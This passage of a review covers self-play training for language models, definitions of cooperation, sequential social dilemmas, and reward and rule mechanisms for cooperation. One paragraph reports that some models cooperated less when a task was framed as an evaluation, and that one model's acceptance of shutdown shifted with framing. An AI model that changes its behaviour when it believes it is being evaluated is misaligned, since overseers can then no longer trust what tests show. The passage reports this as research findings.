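A model's score can rise even when its rewards carry no information. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

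One explanation is that the model's training data included the questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards helped consistently on a new benchmark whose questions were not in the training data. A rival explanation is that the training algorithm strengthens the model's existing tendencies. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's choices are, and that the wording of the prompt alone can shift the model's score before training. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unsettled.

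This matters for self-play because most of the evidence comes from Qwen models, and MATH-500 is a common test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorised questions in Qwen3-8B. But memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the gains. Octothinker, from the Llama family, gained 8 points in SPIRAL, and Qwen3-4B-Base roughly doubled its score on AIME 2025, from 6.2 to 13.3.

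Liu and colleagues also argue that noisy rewards cannot explain the gains, because training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. But a player still beats a random opponent more often by reasoning well than by reasoning badly, so those rewards were informative. Choosing the winner at random would be a better test.

### Models that set their own problems

In another kind of self-play, the model writes problems for itself instead of playing a game. One copy, the proposer, invents questions, and another, the solver, answers them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, explain the method through an earlier system called R-Zero. The solver answers each question several times, and s is the share of attempts that agree on the most common answer. The proposer's reward is

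min(s, 1 − s) − penalty for repetition

The first term is 0.5, its maximum, when five of ten answers agree, and 0.1 when nine agree. The proposer therefore looks for questions that are hard but not impossible for the solver. The solver then trains to give the most common answer.

The proposer and solver are not playing a zero-sum game, since the proposer's reward is highest when the solver is unsure and zero when all the solver's answers agree. The rewards are also less reliable than those in a game like tic-tac-toe, where the rules always determine the real winner. If most of the solver's answers are wrong in the same way, the solver learns the error. But the questions can cover mathematics directly.

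Training on games and training on problems the system sets itself have produced similar results. On seven mathematics benchmarks, *R-Diverse* reports averages of 42.6 for the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, 47.0 for SPIRAL, which trains on games, and 49.1 and 46.4 for R-Zero and Absolute Zero, which set their own problems. The comparison may be unfair to SPIRAL, because three of the scores listed for it match the ones Liu and colleagues published for a model trained on poker alone.

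R-Zero typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds, and its scores drift back towards those of the base model. Its penalty for repetition compares only the wording of questions within a batch, so the proposer can return to questions from earlier rounds, much as game-playing agents cycle through old strategies. The proposer can also reuse a question with a different story, turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. *R-Diverse* stores past questions and compares the programs that would solve them. The model then kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.6.

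Gains from self-play often seem to stall. *SPICE* (2025) reports that most self-play methods for language models improve at first but soon reach limits. Its own method draws questions from a large collection of documents to keep them varied and to ground the answers. Liu and colleagues also saw their gains level off in long runs. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) studied Absolute Zero and concluded that the proposer drives improvement by supplying varied and increasingly difficult questions, but that the base model limits how well the system can reason. If so, self-play mainly makes a model better at using abilities it already has.

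### Testing the effect of a learning opponent

The main evidence that the opponent must also learn for skills to carry over comes from comparisons with fixed opponents. In *SPIRAL*, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 34.0 before training and 43.4 after self-play on Kuhn poker. Training on the same game against a fixed opponent lowered its score, to 29.6 with a Mistral model and 33.4 with a Gemini model. In *MARSHAL*, a model trained on poker against a fixed expert scored zero on every other game.

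These results show that training against a fixed opponent can fail badly, but they are poor estimates of the benefit of a learning opponent. A score of zero on every other game looks more like a general breakdown than a lack of useful practice. The fixed opponents also differed from the learner in strength. Early in training, the model won none of its games against Gemini, so it had few successes to learn from, whereas in self-play it always wins about half.

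A cleaner experiment would start every model from the same weights and match the number of updates, the amount of text the learner trains on and the format of the answers. Four comparisons with ordinary self-play would then separate the possible causes:

| Alternative to self-play | What a lead for self-play would show |
|---|---|
| Play against a frozen copy of the starting model | An opponent that improves is useful |
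| Play against checkpoints saved from another self-play run | The opponent must adapt along with this learner, beyond getting stronger |
| Play the same games, but draw the winner at random | The result of the game carries useful information |
| Practise on ordinary problems with checkable answers | Games teach something that other problems do not |

The second comparison is the most specific because the saved opponents would improve on much the same schedule as in self-play but would not share the learner's current weaknesses. Kim's experiment on legal arguments, which found no benefit from an attacker, is broadly similar.

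The starting model should already be able to reason and follow instructions, because otherwise almost any training will produce a large gain. The tests should include questions written after the model's training data was collected, and the models should come from several families. For starting models that already have these abilities, existing studies suggest an effect of roughly two points or less in most cases. With a margin like the 0.5 points in SPIRAL's three runs, a few runs per condition should be enough to detect that effect.

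## What counts as cooperation between self-interested learners

In mixed-motive games, learners that each pursue their own reward may or may not end up cooperating. This differs from zero-sum games, where opponents gain nothing by helping each other, and from games with one shared reward, where teammates have no reason not to help. We need a definition of cooperation to tell whether it has occurred, but people use the word loosely. *Taxonomy of Cooperation and Reciprocity* lists ten things called cooperation, including altruism, formal obligation and allegiance, and finds many of them barely related.

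*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes problems of cooperation as those in which agents look for ways to improve their welfare jointly. A more exact definition for learning agents is that an agent cooperates if it follows a policy that leaves everyone better off when all follow it than when all follow an alternative, despite having some reason to choose the alternative. It might gain by exploiting the others, or fear that they will exploit it.

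### The dilemma inequalities

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses four conditions to decide whether a two-player game is a social dilemma. T, R, P and S stand for the same payoffs as in the prisoner's dilemma.

1. R > P. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S. A cooperator does better with another cooperator than with a defector.
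3. 2R > T + S. Two cooperators earn more than they would by taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, which gives a motive of greed, or P > S, which gives a motive of fear, or both.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can settle for a hare. Hunting the stag counts as cooperating.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) | Stag hunt (T = 3, R = 4, P = 1, S = 0) |
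|---|---|---|
| R > P | 3 > 1, holds | 4 > 1, holds |
| R > S | 3 > 0, holds | 4 > 0, holds |
| 2R > T + S | 6 > 5, holds | 8 > 3, holds |
| Greed: T > R | 5 > 3, holds | 3 > 4, fails |
| Fear: P > S | 1 > 0, holds | 1 > 0, holds |

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are both social dilemmas, but trust is enough to solve only the stag hunt. Suppose a hunter's partner goes for the stag with probability q. Hunting the stag gives the hunter an average payoff of 4q, and hunting the hare gives 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, so the stag is the better choice whenever q is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection gives a higher payoff however likely the partner is to cooperate.

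### Coordination, altruism and obedience

Agents coordinate when they fit their actions together, whether or not their interests conflict. The two robots in the corridor have a pure coordination problem. If keeping left counts as cooperating and keeping right as defecting, R and P are both 1, so the first condition fails. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of drivers, who coordinate by agreeing on a side of the road and cooperate by staying on it when they could get ahead by crossing over.

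The stag hunt is hard to place on either side of this border. Like the corridor, it has two equilibria, and two hunters who trust each other need only choose the same one. But hunting hare is safer than hunting stag, whereas neither side of the corridor is safer than the other. The stag hunt is therefore still a dilemma, because both hunters do worse if they both make the safer choice than if they both hunt stag.

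*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* uses "altruism" to mean a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff for another's benefit. A cooperator, by contrast, may expect to gain. The two can be hard to tell apart because the same helpful act can come from either motive. Du and colleagues note that in multi-agent learning, "altruism" often means only that an agent's reward includes the welfare of others, with no sacrifice implied.

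In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to separate generosity from help given for later rewards in language models. Each model had to earn credits in a fictional world to pay to keep running, and it chose between packages of tasks that paid different amounts to itself and to another model. In the baseline, the other model would not learn of the choice. Claude Fable 5.1 treated a credit for almost any partner as worth one of its own. Its choices hardly changed when it was told that future partners would see its record, so concern for its reputation probably doesn't explain its generosity. GPT-5.6 Sol gave more when its choices were public, which suggests that some of its help was a means to later rewards.

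An obedient agent does what someone else has ordered or arranged, so it can help a group without weighing its own interests, and its help may stop when the orders change. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that giving one system the right objective does not settle what happens when several capable systems share an environment.

In the same experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 became much less cooperative when the prompt described the task as an evaluation scored by the average credits a model obtained. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to earn 10,000 extra credits for a partner described as its "continuation", but almost never for a "fork", although the two descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder warn that the framing of a task, and the role it suggests, can change current models' behaviour dramatically.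 It is therefore hard to tell whether a generous model is cooperating or doing what the prompt seems to ask for.

Learning creates another hard case, in which two agents leave each other in peace only because neither has discovered how to defect. They cooperate if judged by results, but neither has passed up a known chance to gain by defecting, and the peace may end as soon as one of them learns more. This differs from what biologists call by-product mutualism, in which selfish behaviour happens to benefit others. *Game theory in biology* gives the example of animals that join a flock for their own safety and so make their neighbours safer. These animals would gain nothing by leaving the flock, but the agents would gain by defecting if they knew how.

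Outcomes alone are often not enough to distinguish these cases. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, built agents that judge a partner only by their own past rewards. This approach works in a large class of games, but they show its limits and discuss the need to understand the intentions behind an action.

### Why cooperation belongs to policies

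In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move. In a simulated world, a step to the left may take an agent towards food, out of a rival's way or into position to attack, so only a pattern of behaviour over many steps can count as cooperation or defection. Agents can also cooperate to varying degrees, and can react to what they see of a partner's behaviour while it is still under way.

Leibo and colleagues therefore define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. Take a policy C from the first set and D from the second. Let V(x, y) be the discounted reward that an agent can expect from a given starting state if it follows x and its partner follows y. Then

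R = V(C, C), S = V(C, D), T = V(D, C), P = V(D, D)

The game is a sequential social dilemma if these four numbers satisfy the dilemma inequalities from at least some starting states.

The definition leaves researchers to decide which policies are cooperative. They have to pick a behaviour to measure, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither. A finer scale may still only rank policies. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) blended a cooperative policy with a defecting one in various proportions. They point out that a policy with a cooperation degree of 0.6 is more cooperative than one with 0.3, but not twice as cooperative.

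### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tested these ideas in two grid worlds, each with two independent learners that used a neural-network version of Q-learning.

In Gathering, players collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple reappears after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time, which earns nothing directly but leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. When apples are plentiful, one player cannot collect them all, so it gains nothing by removing the other.

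In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are within that radius. A larger bonus for joint captures, or a larger radius, led to more joint captures. The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. Sometimes they met first and then hunted together, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other.

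To see what dilemma the players faced, Leibo and colleagues turned the learned policies back into a payoff table:

1. They trained agents under many settings of each game.
2. They labelled the policies by the conditions of training. In Gathering, policies from worlds with plentiful apples and brief removal counted as cooperative, and policies from worlds with scarce apples and long removal counted as defecting. In Wolfpack, a large radius and bonus produced the cooperators, and a small radius and bonus the defectors.
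3. They drew policies from both groups, matched them against each other for an episode, and entered the rewards in the table.
4. They repeated this until the averages settled, then checked the inequalities.

In Gathering, most of the settings that met the conditions were prisoner's dilemmas. Mutual defection was better than being exploited because two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken. In chicken, there is greed but no fear. Some settings of each game were not dilemmas.

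### Unwilling or unable

Gathering and Wolfpack can both be prisoner's dilemmas, but they differ in whether cooperation or defection is harder to learn. In Gathering it is defection, because firing accurately at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack it is cooperation, because hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

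One objection to the whole method is that the number of shots an agent fires depends both on whether aggression is rewarded and on whether the agent has learned it, so a peaceful agent may simply be bad at shooting. The payoff table only partly solves this problem, because it is computed from learned policies. If the defectors are unskilled, the measured temptation T will be too small.

Leibo and colleagues treat the mixture as a strength of their model, since people in real dilemmas also have to learn how to carry out their choices. That is a fair defence if the aim is to describe how behaviour emerges, but it does not help to predict what agents will do once they are competent.

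*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading the mixture can be. In a game called Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives a reward of 2, divided equally among all the agents, so each of five players gets 0.4. Five agents trained together from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, which looks like a typical failure to cooperate.

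But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green ones earns more in the long run, because the other players later eat the extra green mushrooms and share the reward. Even a purely selfish agent should therefore prefer green. The five agents had not learned this because the benefit arrives many steps later. When Willis and colleagues began with one player, who keeps the full reward of 2, and added the others gradually, the agents did learn it. They also found that total reward was highest when one of the five defected, so the game does not meet their definition of a social dilemma. The agents looked selfish because they had not learned what was in their own interest. In the reverse case, agents look peaceful because they have not learned to attack.

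### Schelling diagrams

With more than two players, a payoff table quickly becomes unwieldy. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting, depending on how many of the others cooperate. In an invented example with five players, if k of them cooperate, each cooperator earns 2k and each defector earns 2k + 3.

| Others who cooperate | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
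|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 |

The diagram plots the last two columns as lines. The line for defecting is always higher by 1, so each player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do. The only equilibrium is therefore for all five to defect and earn 3 each. If all cooperated, they would earn 10 each. A player who switches to cooperating loses 1 but gives each of the other four 2 more, so the group gains 7.

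*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) applies the two-player conditions to such diagrams. Universal cooperation must give each player a higher payoff than universal defection (10 > 3) and than cooperating alone (10 > 2). Defecting must also give a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed). The example has both fear and greed. In a stag hunt the lines cross, so a player should cooperate once enough others do.

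Du and colleagues define the minimum viable coalition as the smallest number of cooperators who each earn more than they would if everyone defected. Here it is two, since two cooperators earn 4 each. The larger this number, the more coordination it generally takes to escape the dilemma.

In simulated worlds, researchers need cooperating and defecting policies before they can draw the lines. In an apple-harvesting game, Hughes and colleagues obtained cooperators by blocking some agents from picking apples where few were left. This is a legitimate way to measure how restraint affects everyone's rewards. But the blocked agents had no choice, so their restraint is closer to obedience than to cooperation, and it gives no reason to expect that a learner free to pick those apples would hold back.

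### The commons

The harvesting game comes from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, and later work usually calls it Commons Harvest. Apples are worth 1 each and grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples lie within two squares:

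| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| More than 4 | 0.1 |

A patch picked bare therefore stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps, with no direct reward or penalty.

A single Q-learner learned to harvest without destroying its supply. Groups of independent Q-learners went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, apples remained plentiful and the agents stopped using the beam because it had brought them no benefit. The apples lasted only because the agents were still bad at collecting them, though an observer might have called this cooperation. As the agents improved, they stripped the map of apples, and at the low point they collected less than half as many per episode as when they had moved at random.

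After about 1,500 episodes, the agents learned that removing a rival when apples are scarce leaves more for themselves. Fighting spread, but the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. Removed agents can't pick apples, so the fighting reduced the number of harvesters to what the map could support. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam that agents used to remove rivals, the agents used the apples much less sustainably. The group had stopped destroying its commons, though no agent had learned to hold back for the sake of the others.

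Perolat and colleagues also drew a Schelling diagram comparing agents that used the beam with agents that did not. Late in training, an agent always got more reward by using it, so the equilibrium was for everyone to fire. The group did best when seven agents never fired and the rest did. Not firing is therefore a poor definition of cooperation in this game, because a group in which no one fires harvests too much.

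Conflict also let some agents shut others out. When only one agent in twelve could fire, it defended a small territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others, who generally exhausted the rest of the map. When all twelve could fire, rewards were more unequal on maps whose regions had a single entrance, because the first agent to learn to guard one could keep most of the apples for a long time.

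Willis and colleagues confirmed with newer methods that Commons Harvest is a real dilemma. Groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven collapsed. An agent keeps the full value of each apple it picks but shares the loss from slower regrowth with everyone, so its own share of the loss shrinks as the group grows. In their Schelling diagram for seven players, defecting gave an agent a higher reward no matter how many of the others cooperated.

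### Four measures of a group

Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures of the whole group because individual rewards would not have revealed these phases. Let N be the number of agents, L the number of steps in an episode, xᵢ the total reward of agent i, and tᵢ the average step at which that agent collects a reward.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Σ xᵢ / L | Total reward per step |
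| Equality | 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ \|xᵢ − xⱼ\| / (2N Σ xᵢ) | 1 if all earn the same |
| Sustainability | Σ tᵢ / N | Average time at which rewards arrive |
| Peace | (NL − steps spent removed) / L | Average number of agents in play |

In practice, efficiency and equality are each averaged over many episodes. Suppose two agents collect 30 and 10 apples in a 1,000-step episode. Efficiency is the total collected per step, 40 / 1,000, or 0.04. Equality is 1 − 40 / 160, or 0.75, where 40 is the difference of 20 counted once for each agent, and 160 is twice the number of agents times the total number of apples.

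Efficiency doesn't depend on who gets the reward, so it would still be 0.04 if one agent took all 40 apples. Equality would then fall to 0.5, the lowest value possible for two agents. But equality doesn't depend on the total reward, so it reaches its maximum of 1 even if two agents get only one apple each. Judging cooperation by equality also assumes that equal rewards are the right goal. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) studies dilemmas in which payoffs differ between agents, where an equal split may require far more restraint from one side.

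Sustainability depends on when rewards arrive, not on how many there are. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, while a group that collects a single apple at step 900 scores 900. Peace counts only removals, so it leaves out the harm agents do by emptying the map of apples. It also treats an agent as at peace when that agent stays away from a guarded territory to avoid being shot.

Du and colleagues found little agreement on how to measure cooperativeness beyond total reward, and most other measures suit only one task. Using efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace together helps, because a rise in efficiency alongside a fall in peace revealed the fighting in the commons. But all four cover only the agents in the group. If the apples belonged to someone else, a group that stole them could still score well on every measure.

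## Changing rewards and rules so that cooperation pays

More training doesn't remove the incentive to overharvest in Commons Harvest. A designer who wants the group to cooperate can change what each agent values, for example by giving it a share of the others' rewards. The designer can instead leave the agents selfish and change the rules of the game, through fines, payments, contracts or reputations. Leibo and colleagues call such systems of rules "institutions".

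### The smallest incentive that works

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an outside authority can make cooperation the best choice, whatever the partner does, by fining every defector more than 2. Without the fine, a player whose partner cooperates gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so the fine must be more than 2 to make cooperating better. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so a fine of more than 1 is enough. A bonus for cooperating would also have to be more than 2, because only the difference between the two payoffs matters.

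The players also need no outside money if a defector has to compensate a partner who cooperated. Here too, any compensation above 2 is enough. The table shows one player's payoffs when the fine, bonus or compensation is 3.

| Rule | Both cooperate | Only the partner cooperates | Only this player cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Fine for defecting | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
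| Bonus for cooperating | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Defector compensates cooperator | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Once both players cooperate, fines and compensation cost nothing, while the bonuses cost the authority 6 per round, as much as the players earn from the game itself. But fines work only if someone detects the defection, which *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* lists as a requirement of enforcement. If the authority catches only a quarter of defections, the average fine per defection is f/4, so f must be more than 8.

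Changing what the agents value can have the same effect. Suppose each agent adds w times its partner's payoff to its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when w is above 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better when w is above 1/4. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the partner does if the agent cares about its partner's payoff more than two thirds as much as its own.

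### Shared reward

The simplest way to change values is to give every agent the group's total reward (w = 1). No agent can then gain at the group's expense, so in theory the dilemma disappears. But as in any common-interest game, it is still hard for each agent to learn what its own actions contributed to the total.

Suppose each agent's harvest varies by about 5 apples from one episode to the next, independently of the others, and one agent tries a new behaviour that yields one more apple. If it sees only its own harvest, it must detect the extra apple against a variation of 5. If it sees the total harvest, the variation is about 11 for five agents and 50 for a hundred. The number of episodes it needs to detect the improvement from the total grows in proportion to the number of agents.

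Hughes and colleagues argue against optimising group reward partly because of the lazy agent problem. If an agent's clumsy exploration hinders a capable teammate, it learns from the shared reward to stand still. This looks like free-riding, although the agent has no selfish motive. They also argue that agents trained on a group's reward adapt too closely to their particular partners, and that privacy may prevent anyone from knowing the group's reward. Another difficulty is that when agents belong to different owners, each owner would prefer the others' agents to be the generous ones.

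### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues instead gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards, adapting a model from behavioural economics. At each step, agent i learns from the adjusted reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α / (N − 1)] Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is its reward from the game, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all the others. The α term is a penalty for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy, and the β term is a penalty for earning more, which they call guilt. Agents collect apples at different moments, so the formula compares running totals that fade over time:

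eᵢ ← γλeᵢ + rᵢ

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast the total fades.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a guilty agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 − 5β, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating if β is above 0.4. But if its partner defects, it still gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Guilt this strong removes greed but not fear, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Envy increases fear, because an envious agent that cooperates with a defector gets −5α instead of 0. Envy can help only if the agent has some way to act against defectors.

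The experiments used groups of five agents in two grid worlds, Harvest and Cleanup. Harvest was a version of Commons Harvest in which agents could fine one another instead of removing one another. A fine reduced the reward of the agent that imposed it by 1 and its target's reward by 50. Agents could also fine one another in Cleanup, which researchers have since used to study secret coalitions. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in a river and slows their growth. If nobody cleans the river, apples stop appearing and nobody earns anything. An agent has to leave the field to clean, and the new apples go to whoever picks them.

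Ordinary actor-critic agents failed to cooperate in either world. In Cleanup, groups of guilty agents learned to cooperate, with two of the five regularly cleaning the river. Envy didn't help, probably because a fine discourages what an agent is doing without showing it that cleaning would be better. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it, but a single envious agent got the group to harvest sustainably by fining agents that picked too much. The fines wasted a large part of what the group gained.

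The best value of β was 0.05, far below the 0.4 needed in the prisoner's dilemma. A small value can work partly because the penalty applies at every step until the running totals fade. If γλ were 0.95, an extra apple that kept an agent ahead of everyone would bring penalties totaling 0.05 × 20 = 1, equal to the reward for the apple.

The guilt or envy penalty also stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed it. They conclude that these penalties help agents connect an action with harm that would otherwise appear only much later. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better learning rather than a change of motive, much as selfish agents did better in Externality Mushrooms once they learned what was good for them.

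Agents without designed values can also exploit agents that have them. Guilt applies only when an agent is ahead, so it doesn't stop a guilty agent from cleaning while a selfish one eats. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are quite exploitable, and cooperation in Cleanup required most of the group to have the same values. Envious agents are harder to exploit but can be destructive. In a small test game, they pressed a button that removed a richer player's apples, although they gained nothing by it.

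### Rewarding influence

The inequality penalties require agents to see one another's rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by rewarding an agent for affecting what others do. After agent k takes an action, the training program works out how another agent j would have behaved had k acted differently. Agent k's influence on j is

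c = Σ p(a | k's action) ln [p(a | k's action) / p(a)]

where the sum runs over j's possible actions a, and p(a) is the average probability of a over everything k might have done. Agent k adds up its influence on all the others and receives a weighted sum of this and its ordinary reward.

Suppose k moves half the time, and j goes north with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stays still. Overall, j goes north with probability 0.5. When k moves, its influence on j is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If j ignored k, the influence would be zero.

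Groups that included agents with this reward eventually collected more in both Cleanup and Harvest than groups of ordinary agents. They also did better than agents that could see everyone's actions but received no influence reward. In one Cleanup run, the influencer moved only when it was going for an apple, so another agent could tell from its movements that there were apples out of sight.

Jaques and colleagues infer from the higher totals that the agents had learned to cooperate. The apple signal is weaker evidence of cooperation than it seems, because it shows better coordination but does not require the influencer to give up anything. The researchers also warn that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways. Blocking a corridor, for example, changes what the others do.

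In another experiment, agents earned the influence reward only through messages. Jaques and colleagues argue that this solves the problem, because listeners learn from their own game rewards and will ignore messages that don't help them. This is a good reason to expect messages to be useful on average, but a speaker that is usually worth believing could still lie occasionally.

### Who pays for enforcement

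If agents keep their selfish values, the rules must penalize defection, and somebody has to apply them. In the five-player example used for the Schelling diagram, a player loses 1 by cooperating and adds 2 to the payoff of each of the others. A lone defector would therefore do better to cooperate if the fine for defecting were more than 1. Suppose that a player who imposes the fine loses 0.5. Each of the four cooperators would gain 1.5 by imposing it, but 2 if somebody else did. If they all wait for one another, nobody fines the defector.

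Punishing defectors lowers the punisher's own reward, so an agent may cooperate in the game itself but leave the punishing to others. This is called the second-order free-rider problem. A further rule could punish agents that fail to punish, but enforcing that rule would also lower the enforcer's reward.

One approach is to create a central authority. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) took this idea from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that people can escape a war of all against all only by submitting to a sovereign. Long's Q-learning agents could vote to establish a sovereign that changed their rewards, and they learned to cooperate. Long also let them account for each other's learning, so the sovereign may not be the only reason they cooperated. Outside a simulation, a sovereign also has to be paid for and trusted.

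Another approach is to give some agents their own motive to enforce the rules. The envious agent in Harvest enforced them because it disliked falling behind. Fining also took relatively little reward from the agent that did it, since the target lost fifty times as much.

Enforcers can also keep the fines they impose, but they still have to learn whom to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn this, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), describes an experiment in which eight agents at a time gathered berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent began to earn only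 1 point per berry.

Because of the delay, groups without a rule never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. Other groups had a rule against eating it. An agent that broke the rule appeared in a different colour to the others. Whoever then hit it with a beam gained a net 15 points, and the offender lost 35. An agent that hit an innocent one lost 20 points, and its victim lost 35. In these groups, the agents first became good at punishing offenders and only then began to avoid the berry.

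A third set of groups also had a rule against eating a harmless berry. They ate less poison than groups with only the useful rule, and unlike some of those groups, they did not go back to punishing innocent agents. Köster and colleagues suggest that the extra rule gave the agents more practice in enforcement. But the total reward was higher only in the middle of training, because every correct punishment still reduced the group's reward by 20 points. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had already shown in a formal model that groups with more silly rules achieve higher payoffs if those rules do not themselves reduce payoffs.

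The berry experiment answers only part of the free-rider objection. It shows that agents can learn to enforce rules more reliably with more practice. But the environment supplied the rules and made punishment profitable, so the agents never had to decide who would take on the burden of enforcing them. Avoiding poison is also in each agent's own interest, whereas a rule against overharvesting requires agents to give something up. And enforcers who live on fines have a reason to welcome offences, or to want more rules that people will break.

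### Mediators and contracts

Agents can also agree in advance on arrangements that leave little to punish. A mediator is a third party to which players may hand over their decision. It announces its plan beforehand, for example to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. With the usual payoffs, a player can then expect:

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates directly | Partner defects directly |
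|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate directly** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect directly** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Players can refuse to delegate, but delegating is never worse for them than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if their partner delegates too.

A contract, such as the compensation rule in the first table, makes players pay one another depending on what they do. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that unilateral promises of payment do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so in many later designs a contract takes effect only if the players accept it. Mediators and contracts both need an outsider, either to operate the mediator as announced or to make sure that the payments go through.

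### Comparing the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested how well such arrangements work among language models, using four social dilemmas:

- **The prisoner's dilemma**, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- **The traveller's dilemma**, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower number receives it plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Each player wants to name slightly less than the other, which drives both down to 2.
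- **A trust game**, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the proceeds. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.
- **A public goods game**, in which three players each keep a point or put it in a pot. The pot grows by half and is divided equally, so a player gets back only half of what it puts in.

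The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. They played every possible match-up three times under each of these mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners each round and could see the new partner's recent games. In a fuller version, they could also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
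- **Mediation.** Each player proposed a mediator, the players voted, and each then chose whether to delegate to the winner.
- **Contracts.** Players proposed and voted on contracts in the same way, and the winning contract took effect if they all accepted it.

In theory, all four can support cooperation as an equilibrium, given enough future rounds and, for reputation, enough information about the past. But everyone defecting is still an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which outcome the models will reach.

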